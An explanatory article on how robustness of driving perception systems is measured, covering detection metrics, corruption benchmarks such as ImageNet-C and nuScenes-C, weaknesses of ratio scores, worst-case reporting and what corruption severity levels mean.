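# How robustness is measured in object detection and classification for autonomous driving

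## What does it mean for a driving perception system to be robust?

An autonomous vehicle's perception system is robust if it keeps detecting and classifying objects correctly when the input is worse than the training data or different from it. The system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and classes. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes this as a pipeline in which sensors record images and point clouds, software filters, aligns and sometimes fuses the recordings, and learned models detect, classify and track the objects. The results go to the software that plans and controls the drive.

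The learned models are mostly neural networks, functions whose numerical settings come from training on large sets of labelled examples. They do well on inputs that resemble those examples and can do much worse on others. The planner relies on the perception system's output, so if the system misses a pedestrian, the planner will not brake for them. If the system reports an object that is not there, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily.

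### What classifiers and detectors output

A classifier takes an image and returns one label. ISO (2023), in part 2 of its 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, describes it as a mathematical function that takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for every class in a fixed set, and outputs the class with the highest probability. Given a cropped picture of a road sign, the probabilities might be 0.91 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit". The highest probability is the model's confidence. It comes from the same calculation as the label, so it can be high when the label is wrong. A plain classifier always returns a class from its fixed set, even if the picture shows something outside that set, such as a cow.

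A detector takes a whole scene and returns zero or more detections, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. The box is a rectangle in a camera image, or a block with a position, size and heading in three-dimensional data. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class to a well-placed box, or get the class right but misplace the box. Developers usually discard detections below a confidence threshold, and their choice of threshold changes the mix of errors.

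### From boxes to a score

To score a detector, testers need a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area the two boxes cover together}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and even a small shift can lower it considerably. If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they overlap on 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

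A detection is a true positive if its class is right, its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold (often 0.5), and no more confident detection has already matched that box. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the minimum confidence for detections can raise recall but never reduce it, and it usually reduces precision.

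Which of the two matters more depends on the job. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) compares a children's video filter, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose operator may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. In driving, both errors are dangerous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, lists phantom braking as a result of false positives and failure to react to a real hazard as a result of missed objects.

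Average precision (AP) avoids fixing the confidence floor in advance. Testers sort the detections of one class from most to least confident, go down the list, and compute precision and recall at each step. Suppose a set of test images contains four cars and the detector returns five detections of class "car":

| Detection | Confidence | IoU with a true box | Result at threshold 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
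|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each newly found car adds a quarter to recall, and the car that the detector never found adds nothing:

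$$\text{AP} = 0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 0.69$$

Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways, which makes almost no difference here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.45 on pedestrians, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.57. Some benchmarks also average over a series of IoU thresholds, so two figures both called mAP may not be comparable.

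The example also shows how much AP depends on choices outside the detector. Raising the IoU threshold to 0.7 makes detection 4 a false positive and lowers AP from 0.69 to 0.50, although no box has moved. The confidences affect AP only through their order. If fog halved every confidence in the table, the order would not change and AP would stay at 0.69. But a vehicle that reacts only to detections with confidence above 0.5 would go from reacting to four of the five detections to reacting to none.

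### Four kinds of hard input

Corruption is unintended degradation of an image, such as from fog, rain on the lens, motion blur or sensor noise. The scene is ordinary, and the correct answer is the same as it would be for a clean image. Corruption is comparatively easy to test because a tester can add artificial fog to a clean image and compare the system's outputs before and after.

A shift in scenery or place changes what is in front of the sensor, while the sensor itself still works perfectly. A detector trained on dry suburban streets might be used in a snowy old town with narrow lanes and unfamiliar signs. Testers usually have no matching clean image, so they have to compare two whole datasets. ISO (2025), in a draft of part 3 of the 24029 series, distinguishes pairs of datasets, one normal and one abnormal, from pairs of data points that differ only in the condition under study. Paired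 images isolate the effect of that condition better, because datasets from two cities will differ in many respects at once.

An object of unknown class, such as a sofa on a motorway, is a different problem because the correct label is not among the model's options. A classifier will give the sofa the wrong label. A detector may miss it entirely, and ordinary mAP does not include the miss because it covers only the classes labelled in the test set. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the only known way to reduce the danger is to train on data from every possible road condition, but they doubt that anyone can collect it all.

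An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed to make the model err. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as 80 km/h. Because attackers choose changes that cause failures, a good average over a thousand random changes is weak evidence of how a model would perform under attack.

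The literature does not sort these cases consistently. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, report that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 has only two categories, adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, and that the second includes changes in the data distribution. The "adversarial" conditions in Vassilev and colleagues' simulations include patches designed to fool a model, but also a bush, a pole and a pedestrian in front of the sign. Comparing two figures for "adversarial robustness" therefore requires checking which conditions each test included.

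### How standards and surveys define robustness

The older definition comes from general systems engineering. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to that field, quotes a 2010 standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in the car industry, uses nearly the same wording. It distinguishes robustness from reliability, which it treats as the probability of working without failure for a given time in specified environments.

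The newer definition, which Wang and colleagues call widely accepted, defines robustness as an AI system's ability, "under any circumstances", to "maintain its level of performance". It appears in several ISO standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 25059, replaced "ability" with "degree", which makes robustness something to measure.

The criteria "functions correctly" and "maintains its level" can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose detector A has an mAP of 0.80 in clear weather and 0.60 in fog, while detector B has 0.45 and 0.44. B maintains its level far better, but A is still the much better detector in fog. A measured drop in performance therefore means little without the starting level.

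The phrase "any circumstances" is a bigger problem. No camera system could satisfy it literally, because no camera works with mud over the lens. Tamponi and colleagues object that such general definitions leave open which changes count, which aspect of performance has to hold steady, and how steady. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from engineering practice that measuring an AI system's overall robustness is generally impractical, but that measurement becomes feasible once engineers name specific, well-defined conditions.

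NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses a softer phrase, "under a variety of circumstances", and adds a requirement missing from the ISO wording, that the system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. By that standard, a perception system that reports losing sight of the road in fog is better than one that fails silently. The same document discusses adversarial examples under security, so a developer who follows its headings would treat attacks and fog separately.

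ISO's draft keeps "any circumstances" as a general goal, then narrows it by separating robustness inside the intended domain, which includes rare events and adversarial inputs, from robustness to conditions outside it. The assessor must document which of the two is being tested. In June 2026, ISO still listed the draft as under development, with voting closed.

### The operational design domain

A driving system's intended domain is called its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, light and traffic for which engineers designed it. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, with rain but no snow.

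An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a perception system has to be robust. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast a driverless regional train, for which fog and heavy rain matter a great deal, with a vehicle that works inside a factory, where they generally do not matter. The same detector could be robust enough for the factory but not for the railway.

An ODD condition such as "rain but no snow" covers an enormous variety of images that the neural network could receive, so someone still has to decide which of them a test should include. A vehicle can also meet conditions outside its ODD. For example, one that is not permitted to drive in dense fog may meet a fog bank halfway across a bridge. ISO's draft allows for such cases by accepting that an organisation can achieve robustness by handing control to a human operator. The handover depends on the system flagging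 inputs from outside its domain, so testers then have to measure how well it does this.

### A range, a score and a pass mark

A robustness criterion has three parts: a set of inputs, a score computed over them, and a passing threshold for that score. Tamponi and colleagues describe much the same structure when they ask "robustness to what" and "robustness of what", and they add that the tolerable deviation depends on the risks of the application. ISO's draft requires the assessor to fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise, the assessor could look at the result and set the threshold just below it.

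A claim that a perception system is robust must specify the range of conditions and the performance required. "The detector has an mAP of 0.55 in fog" leaves out how thick the fog was and whether 0.55 is enough to drive on. Benchmarks for weather, blur and noise typically give a range of conditions and a score, but leave the pass mark to safety standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. ISO's draft gives no general number either, and leaves the threshold to the task and its context. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a definitive threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together.

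Vassilev and colleagues' test of stop-sign detection in fog combines a range of conditions, a score and a pass mark. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, with the simulator's fog density set to 0, 33.33 and 66.67 per cent. They also varied other weather and blocked the view. The score was the average confidence of five detectors that the object was a stop sign. To pass, it had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres, the distance needed to stop on a dry road. That distance follows from speed, reaction time and friction. The 0.75 threshold is less firmly grounded. They chose it partly to limit false alarms and partly because researchers commonly use values between 0.70 and 0.80, and they do not present it as a universal safety benchmark.

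## How is accuracy lost to weather, blur and noise scored?

Researchers usually score this loss of accuracy with a corruption benchmark, which consists of a standard set of test images, copies of those images that software has degraded with artificial fog, blur or noise, and a formula that combines the results on all the copies into one or two numbers. The copies keep the original images' labels, so any drop in the score comes from the degradation.

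### How a corruption benchmark is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. It applies 15 programs, each imitating one kind of damage, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three programs add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four imitate digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each program runs at five levels of severity, which gives 75 degraded versions of the image set. Each has its own severity scale, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur need not be equally hard. Where possible, the damage also varies within a level, so no two images get the same fog, for example.

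The classifier should be trained on ordinary images and tested on the 15 corruptions without having seen them before. Earlier studies had found that extra training on one type of blur does not carry over to other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions can score well without having improved on any others. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training but do not forbid it, and they ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Several of the 2026 results below depend on whether the network was trained this way.

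### Corruption error

For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the classifier's error rate at all five levels, meaning the share of images whose most probable label is wrong. They add up the five rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others for every network. The average of the 15 values is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by construction. ResNet-50, a later and much stronger network, scores 76.7%, so it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on a typical corruption, though its actual error rate can't be calculated from the mCE alone.

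A low mCE can also come from a classifier that is simply better at everything. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error rate first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose a new classifier mislabels 24% of clean images and an average of 60% of foggy ones, while AlexNet mislabels 44% and 80%. The new classifier's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75%, so it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet. But its relative corruption error is 36/36, or 100%, because fog raises both classifiers' error rates by 36 percentage points.

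Real networks behaved much like this. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the clean error rate fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the mCE fell with it. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative mCE barely changed across these networks, and even got slightly worse. The newer networks were more accurate in fog mainly because they were more accurate overall.

### Performance under corruption, and the trouble with ratios

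*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) uses the same 15 corruptions to test detectors. It applies them to the test images of two general photo collections and one set of street scenes to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. It also provides four other corruptions for use during development, so that the 15 can be kept for the final test.

Their main score is mean performance under corruption (mPC), the plain average of the detection score over all corruptions and levels. Dividing it by the clean score gives relative performance under corruption (rPC):

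$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

$P_{c,s}$ is average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, under corruption $c$ at level $s$. On PASCAL-C, a box counts as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5, while scores on COCO-C and Cityscapes-C are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so PASCAL-C scores tend to be higher.

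The benchmark became known because detectors kept only about 30 to 60% of their clean performance on it. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on PASCAL-C (60% kept), from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO-C (50%) and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes-C (33%). Michaelis and colleagues point out that the street scenes in Cityscapes-C contain many small objects. These figures are now dated, and even in 2019 the strongest model they tested, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 65% on COCO-C.

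The ratio can favour the worse detector, as can the definition "maintains its level". If detector A scores 50 on clean images and 25 on corrupted ones, its rPC is 50%. Detector B, with 30 and 18, gets 60% and looks more robust, although it scores lower on both sets of images. People like to quote the ratio because it sounds like a direct measure of robustness.

Choosing a detector by rPC can mean picking one that is worse on both clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN only on images repainted with the textures of artworks, to make it rely less on surface texture. Its rPC on COCO-C rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, but its clean score fell from 36.3 to 21.5 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 14.1. Training on a mixture of normal and repainted images gave 34.6 clean and 20.4 corrupted, a gain of 2.2 points under corruption for a loss of 1.7 on clean images.

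The ratio can also make a detector look more robust just because its clean score is higher. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. All four lost about 18 points to corruption, but clean scores ranged from 36.3 for the weakest to 41.3 for the strongest, so rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and require every entry to report the clean score and rPC beside it. That seems right, because readers can calculate the ratio from the two absolute scores but not the reverse.

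### Lidar, fusion and the nuScenes detection score

Photo collections don't contain the lidar faults a vehicle can suffer. According to the survey *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar in 2023 and applied them to three driving datasets to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Four are weather or light conditions (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight). Ten are sensor faults, such as missing lidar points or camera noise. Three come from motion, eight distort individual objects, and two misalign the camera and lidar in space or time. As with ImageNet-C, the training data stay clean. Dong and colleagues corrupted only the validation sets, according to *RoboFusion* (2024), which uses both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

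KITTI-C keeps average precision as its score, but nuScenes has a score of its own. On nuScenes a detection matches a real object if their centres lie close enough together on the ground, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres in place of IoU. Averaging over these thresholds and ten classes gives mAP. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) then combines mAP with five measures of how accurately the detector described the objects it found:

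$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, \text{error}_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked or moving). Half of the score depends on finding objects and half on describing them.

Most detectors on nuScenes convert the sensor data into a map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and look for objects there. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents the RoboBEV benchmark for such models. Its eight camera corruptions are brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, dead cameras and lost frames, each at three levels of severity. Its corrupted dataset is also called nuScenes-C, but it is different from the nuScenes-C with 27 corruptions.

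They report a version of mCE that uses 1 − NDS as the error and an early bird's-eye-view model, DETR3D, as the reference. Their second score is the resilience rate (RR):

$$\text{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3 \times \text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $i$ is the corruption and $l$ the level, and the mean over the eight corruptions is the mRR. (The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) expands mRR as "mean relative robustness".) The mRR is rPC with NDS in place of average precision, and it has the same weakness. DETR3D has a clean NDS of 0.42 and an mRR of 71%, while Sparse4D, a newer model, has a clean NDS of 0.54 and an mRR of 55%. Multiplying each clean score by its mRR gives an average NDS under corruption of 0.30 for both models. Sparse4D therefore has the lower mRR only because it is much better on clean images,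 since the two models are equally good on corrupted ones.

Basing the ratio on NDS can also hide how many objects a detector misses, which matters for a vehicle that has to avoid hitting things. In one test of sensor failure, Xie and colleagues took BEVFusion, a model that combines cameras and lidar, and removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree wedge in front of the car. (With no lidar points at all, every fusion model they tried dropped to an NDS of zero.) BEVFusion kept only 12% of its mAP, which fell from 0.685 to 0.079, but 47% of its NDS, which fell from 0.714 to 0.334. Another fusion model, TransFusion, kept 5% of its mAP and 50% of its NDS. NDS falls less because half of it comes from the five errors, which cover only objects that the detector found. A detector that misses nearly everything but describes the few objects it finds fairly well still gets most of the points in that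 half.

Several of the same researchers then turned the benchmark into a contest, the RoboDrive challenge, held at the ICRA 2024 robotics conference. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 140 teams and nearly a thousand submissions across five tracks, two of them for object detection. The organisers expanded the list to 18 camera corruptions and three lidar failures. Many teams used data augmentation (artificially altering the training images), and some simulated environmental conditions realistically. Scores may partly reflect how well a team guessed what would be tested.

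### Results from 2026

Four papers from 2026 give a fair picture of current results and of how much their protocols differ. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a camera-lidar detector designed so that a damaged sensor does less harm to the data from the other. *RayD3D* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses lidar during training to teach camera-only detectors to judge depth. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an image encoder from Segment Anything, a large general-purpose vision model, to a camera-lidar detector. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make lidar detectors both smaller and more robust.

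| Paper | Test data | Corruptions and severity | Same corruptions in training? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, camera-lidar | nuScenes with added corruptions | Loss of lidar beams, field of view or cameras; weather, light and sensor effects at the heaviest of three levels | No, apart from one side experiment | mRR based on mAP |
| Ding and colleagues, *RayD3D* | RoboBEV | Eight camera corruptions | No in the main runs, yes in a second set | mRR based on NDS |
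| Song and colleagues | KITTI-C and nuScenes-C | All those in the two benchmarks, averaged over levels 1 to 5 | Yes, when pretraining the image encoder | AP or mAP for each corruption |
| Han and colleagues | KITTI and ONCE with added corruptions | Six lidar corruptions at level 4 of 5, mixed in one test set | Yes, half of the training data | AP |

The camera-lidar detector of Ding and colleagues has a clean mAP of 69.5. Its mean resilience rate, the average share of that score it keeps under a list of corruptions, is 94.5% when heavy weather, darkness or blur affects only the cameras and 94.3% when comparable effects hit only the lidar. The rate falls to 84.0% with heavy fog, snow or motion blur in both sensors at once, and to 64.1% with parts of the sensors missing altogether. The detector matches or beats every other model in the comparison on all four rates. BEVFusion, for example, keeps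 55.9% with parts of the sensors missing. Because the four rates differ only in the list of corruptions, a headline such as "94% resilient" means very little without that list.

Song and colleagues' detector loses little accuracy in bad weather, but its image encoder was pretrained to reconstruct clean driving images from versions damaged with the benchmark's own corruption types. On nuScenes-C, their largest model has an mAP of 70.5 on clean data, 69.0 in snow, 68.8 in rain and 68.0 in fog. On KITTI-C, its average precision on cars falls from 88.1 to between 85.5 and 86.8 in the same weather. With the original Segment Anything encoder, the detector scored 56.8 in KITTI-C rain, 30 points lower than with the pretrained one. Some of that gain must come from training on driving images in general, so the effect of the corruptions alone is unknown. The final scores do not show how the detector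 would handle a kind of damage it had not trained on, which is what ImageNet-C's rule was meant to test.

The main results in *RayD3D*, by Ding and colleagues, come from detectors trained only on clean images. The paper separately reports that performance improved further when training included corrupted images.

Han and colleagues acknowledge training on the test corruptions. Their compact version of PointRCNN, a lidar detector, scores 64.4 on corrupted KITTI data for cars at the middle difficulty grade, against 61.0 for the original. Retraining the full-size original on the same half-corrupted data raises its score to 64.7. The added robustness here therefore comes from the training data, and their method keeps it while cutting memory use by about half. They also scored all six corruptions together, with one corruption per frame, which does not give the same result as averaging six separate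 scores. Average precision is calculated from a single ranked list of all detections, so confident false alarms in snowy frames also lower the precision measured for cars found in other frames.

Han and colleagues' tables contain another case where the ratio makes a model look more robust than it is. For pedestrians on KITTI, the compact version of another detector, SECOND, raised the corrupted score from 36.9 to 37.7, while the clean score fell from 51.2 to 45.0. The share of the clean score kept under corruption therefore rose from 72% to 84%, almost entirely because the clean score fell. To their credit, they do not report this ratio.

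Other recent papers test only a small part of a benchmark. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) runs its sensor corruptions at level 3 only. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight from the 27 corruptions in KITTI-C. These choices are defensible for a method aimed at weather, but they mean that "tested on KITTI-C" doesn't tell readers which tests were run, and a ranking assembled from different papers would be close to worthless. The difference between the 30 to 60% reported in 2019 and the 94% reported in 2026 doesn't measure progress either, because the older figure describes camera-only detectors that draw 2D boxes, while the newer one describes a model with an intact second sensor.

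### What averages hide

A mean over corruptions can hide a condition in which the detector barely works, even when the test protocol is identical, as it is for the four RoboBEV models in the table. The last two columns show each model's clean NDS multiplied by its resilience rates. The score for the worst corruption is still an average over three severity levels.

| Model | Clean NDS | Mean resilience rate | Worst corruption | Average NDS under corruption | NDS under worst corruption |
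|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 71% | snow, 45% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| PETR (VoVNet version) | 0.46 | 65% | darkness, 51% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SOLOFusion (fusion version) | 0.54 | 65% | snow, 26% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| BEVerse (tiny version) | 0.47 | 49% | darkness, 13% | 0.23 | 0.06 |

BEVerse's mean resilience rate is 49%, but it keeps 68% of its score with dead cameras and only 13% in the dark, where its NDS of 0.06 makes it practically blind. PETR and SOLOFusion have the same mean resilience rate to the nearest percentage point, but SOLOFusion is clearly better on average and PETR in the worst condition.

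Averaging over severity levels also hides how a detector fails. Suppose one detector scores 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 at the five levels of fog, and another scores 48, 48, 48, 3 and 3. Both average 30, but the second is better in light fog and useless in thick fog. A developer would want to know the level at which its accuracy collapses, and a test at a single level wouldn't show that either.

Averages can also hide differences between distances. On the ONCE dataset, Han and colleagues' version of PointRCNN gained 15.0 points on corrupted data for cars within 30 metres, 6.6 points between 30 and 50 metres, and 0.02 points beyond that. The average gain was about 7 points, even though the method made almost no difference in the far range, which matters most at motorway speed. Averaging over classes can hide losses too. The mean gain across all twelve combinations of dataset, detector and class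 was 4.0 points, but PointRCNN became slightly worse at finding pedestrians on ONCE.

For models with several sensors, the clean score can be the wrong baseline. BEVFusion keeps 95% of its NDS when the camera images are dark, falling from 0.714 to 0.679. But that is worse than using no cameras at all, since the lidar-only version that Xie and colleagues tested scores 0.693.

The obvious reply to all this is to report the worst case next to the mean:

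$$P_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c,\,s} P_{c,s}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance and use worst-case performance only for adversarial inputs. Weather is not chosen to exploit a model's weak points, as an attack is, but it can last for a whole drive. A car that sets off at dusk in December will spend its journey in the condition that BEVerse handles worst, while the average also includes results from bright sunshine that don't apply to that drive. The mean would be the right summary if it weighted each condition by how often it occurs on the road and how much harm a miss does there. The benchmarks weight every corruption equally, so frost on the lens counts as much as a change in brightness.

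The minimum also has a serious weakness, because it depends entirely on the hardest item in the list. Song and colleagues' model averages about 65.5 mAP over the 27 corruptions of nuScenes-C, or 93% of its clean score, but its minimum is 47.3, when the lidar loses part of its field of view. (Its results for motion compensation errors on nuScenes-C and KITTI-C are both 48.3 and match to two decimal places, which is probably a copying mistake in one of them.) For Ding and colleagues' camera-lidar detector, the minimum is 22.8 mAP, with the lidar reduced from 32 beams to one. How much that result matters depends on whether a lidar can plausibly fail in that way and keep running. If a tester adds a completely black image to the list, every camera-only detector gets a minimum of zero, and the score no longer distinguishes between them.

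A worst-case score is informative only if the range of conditions is fixed beforehand, preferably from the vehicle's operational design domain. The most useful thing a paper can publish is the full grid of scores, with one entry for each corruption and level, because readers can then remove the conditions that do not apply to them. Removing a condition can change the ranking. With snow included, PETR has a better worst-case score than SOLOFusion, 0.23 against 0.14. For a robotaxi that never drives in snow, SOLOFusion's worst condition is darkness, where it scores 0.26, and it ranks above PETR.

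## What do severity levels measure, and do they match real weather?

A severity level is a position in a list of software settings, such as the width of a blur or the amount of noise added to each pixel, and has no physical unit. Real weather is even harder to put on a scale because it changes the road, the traffic and the surfaces of cars as well as the image. The evidence so far suggests that average performance across many simulated corruptions is a fair guide to which models will do better in recorded bad weather, although performance in simulated fog alone is a poor predictor of performance in real fog.

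### How strong is "severity 3"?

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures how much each severity level changes an image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues ran 59 degradation programs, at five levels each, on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a general collection of labelled photos. Nineteen of the programs come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 imitate camera and system faults. They used the resulting images, called COCO-Degradation, to test YOLOv10-m, a fast camera-only detector.

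They sort the programs by cause and by visible effect. The cause is the stage at which the damage arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing that turns sensor readings into a picture, or the transfer of data to the rest of the system. The effect is what the damage looks like, such as noise, blur or wrong colours. They wanted both because damage that looks similar can behave differently depending on its cause. For example, blur from a badly focused lens depends on the object's distance, blur from motion depends on speed and exposure time, and smoothing by the camera's software is often the same across the whole frame. A detector that works well with one kind of blur may fail on another.

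To measure strength, they compared each damaged image with its original in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared difference between pixel values (MSE):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a neural network and measures the distance between the features it computes for each. LPIPS is 0 for identical images and rises as they differ more.

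The table gives the average PSNR for seven of the programs. Lower values mean stronger damage.

| Program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, picture-quality version | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet-C version | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
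| Fog, ImageNet-C version | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Gaussian noise gets stronger with each level, as expected. Its PSNR falls steadily, and the squared error at level 5 is about fifteen times that at level 1. Frost at level 4 is milder than at level 3 by both PSNR and SSIM, though slightly stronger by LPIPS. The two programs called "Gaussian blur" use different scales. In the picture-quality version, level 1 makes no measurable change (recorded as 50 dB), and level 4 is about as strong as level 2 of the ImageNet-C version.

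Severity is harder to compare across different kinds of damage, because the ranking depends on the measure. The mildest fog is more severe than the heaviest JPEG compression by PSNR (13.9 dB against 24.4 dB, where lower is worse), but less severe by LPIPS (0.21 against 0.42, where higher is worse). This is probably because fog changes the brightness of almost every pixel but leaves the outlines of nearby objects intact, while compression damages fine texture.

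Some of the measurements look like the result of software faults. Five of the 24 picture-quality programs leave the images unchanged at all five levels, and that set's JPEG program produces images with a PSNR of 4.9 dB at its mildest setting, which is implausibly low for light compression. Becker and colleagues report that ImageNet-C programs generally hurt detection more than picture-quality programs at the same level. They attribute this to the two sets' different aims, but the programs that leave images unchanged probably account for part of the gap.

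### When the objects move but the boxes do not

Elastic transform stretches and bends the picture. It is strongest at level 2, and level 5 is weaker than even level 1 on all three measures. Its scores also contain an error unrelated to image quality, because the program moves the objects in the picture but leaves the labelled boxes where they were.

If a car 100 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, a box placed exactly on its new position has an IoU of 0.67 with the original box. COCO's usual score counts that detection as wrong at six of its ten IoU thresholds. Becker and colleagues warn that the measured performance loss mixes visual damage with this mismatch. The problem is small for a classifier, whose label has no position. But elastic transform is one of the 15 standard corruptions that Michaelis and colleagues carried over to detection, so mean performance under corruption includes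 this error when it is averaged over all 15.

### Why image similarity cannot replace the levels

Testing every corruption at the same decibel value, such as 20 dB, instead of at five levels would not make the tests equally hard. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated fog on 666 driving scenes and tried several dehazers, programs that remove fog from an image before it reaches the detector. In the lightest fog, a detector trained on clear images scored an mAP of 0.561, compared with 0.692 on the clear scenes.

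| Image given to the detector in light fog | PSNR | SSIM | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy image, untreated | 14.0 | 0.746 | 0.561 |
| Dark channel prior, a dehazer from 2009 | 13.0 | 0.648 | 0.627 |
| DehazeFormer-S, a neural dehazer fine-tuned on this fog | 26.4 | 0.890 | 0.609 |
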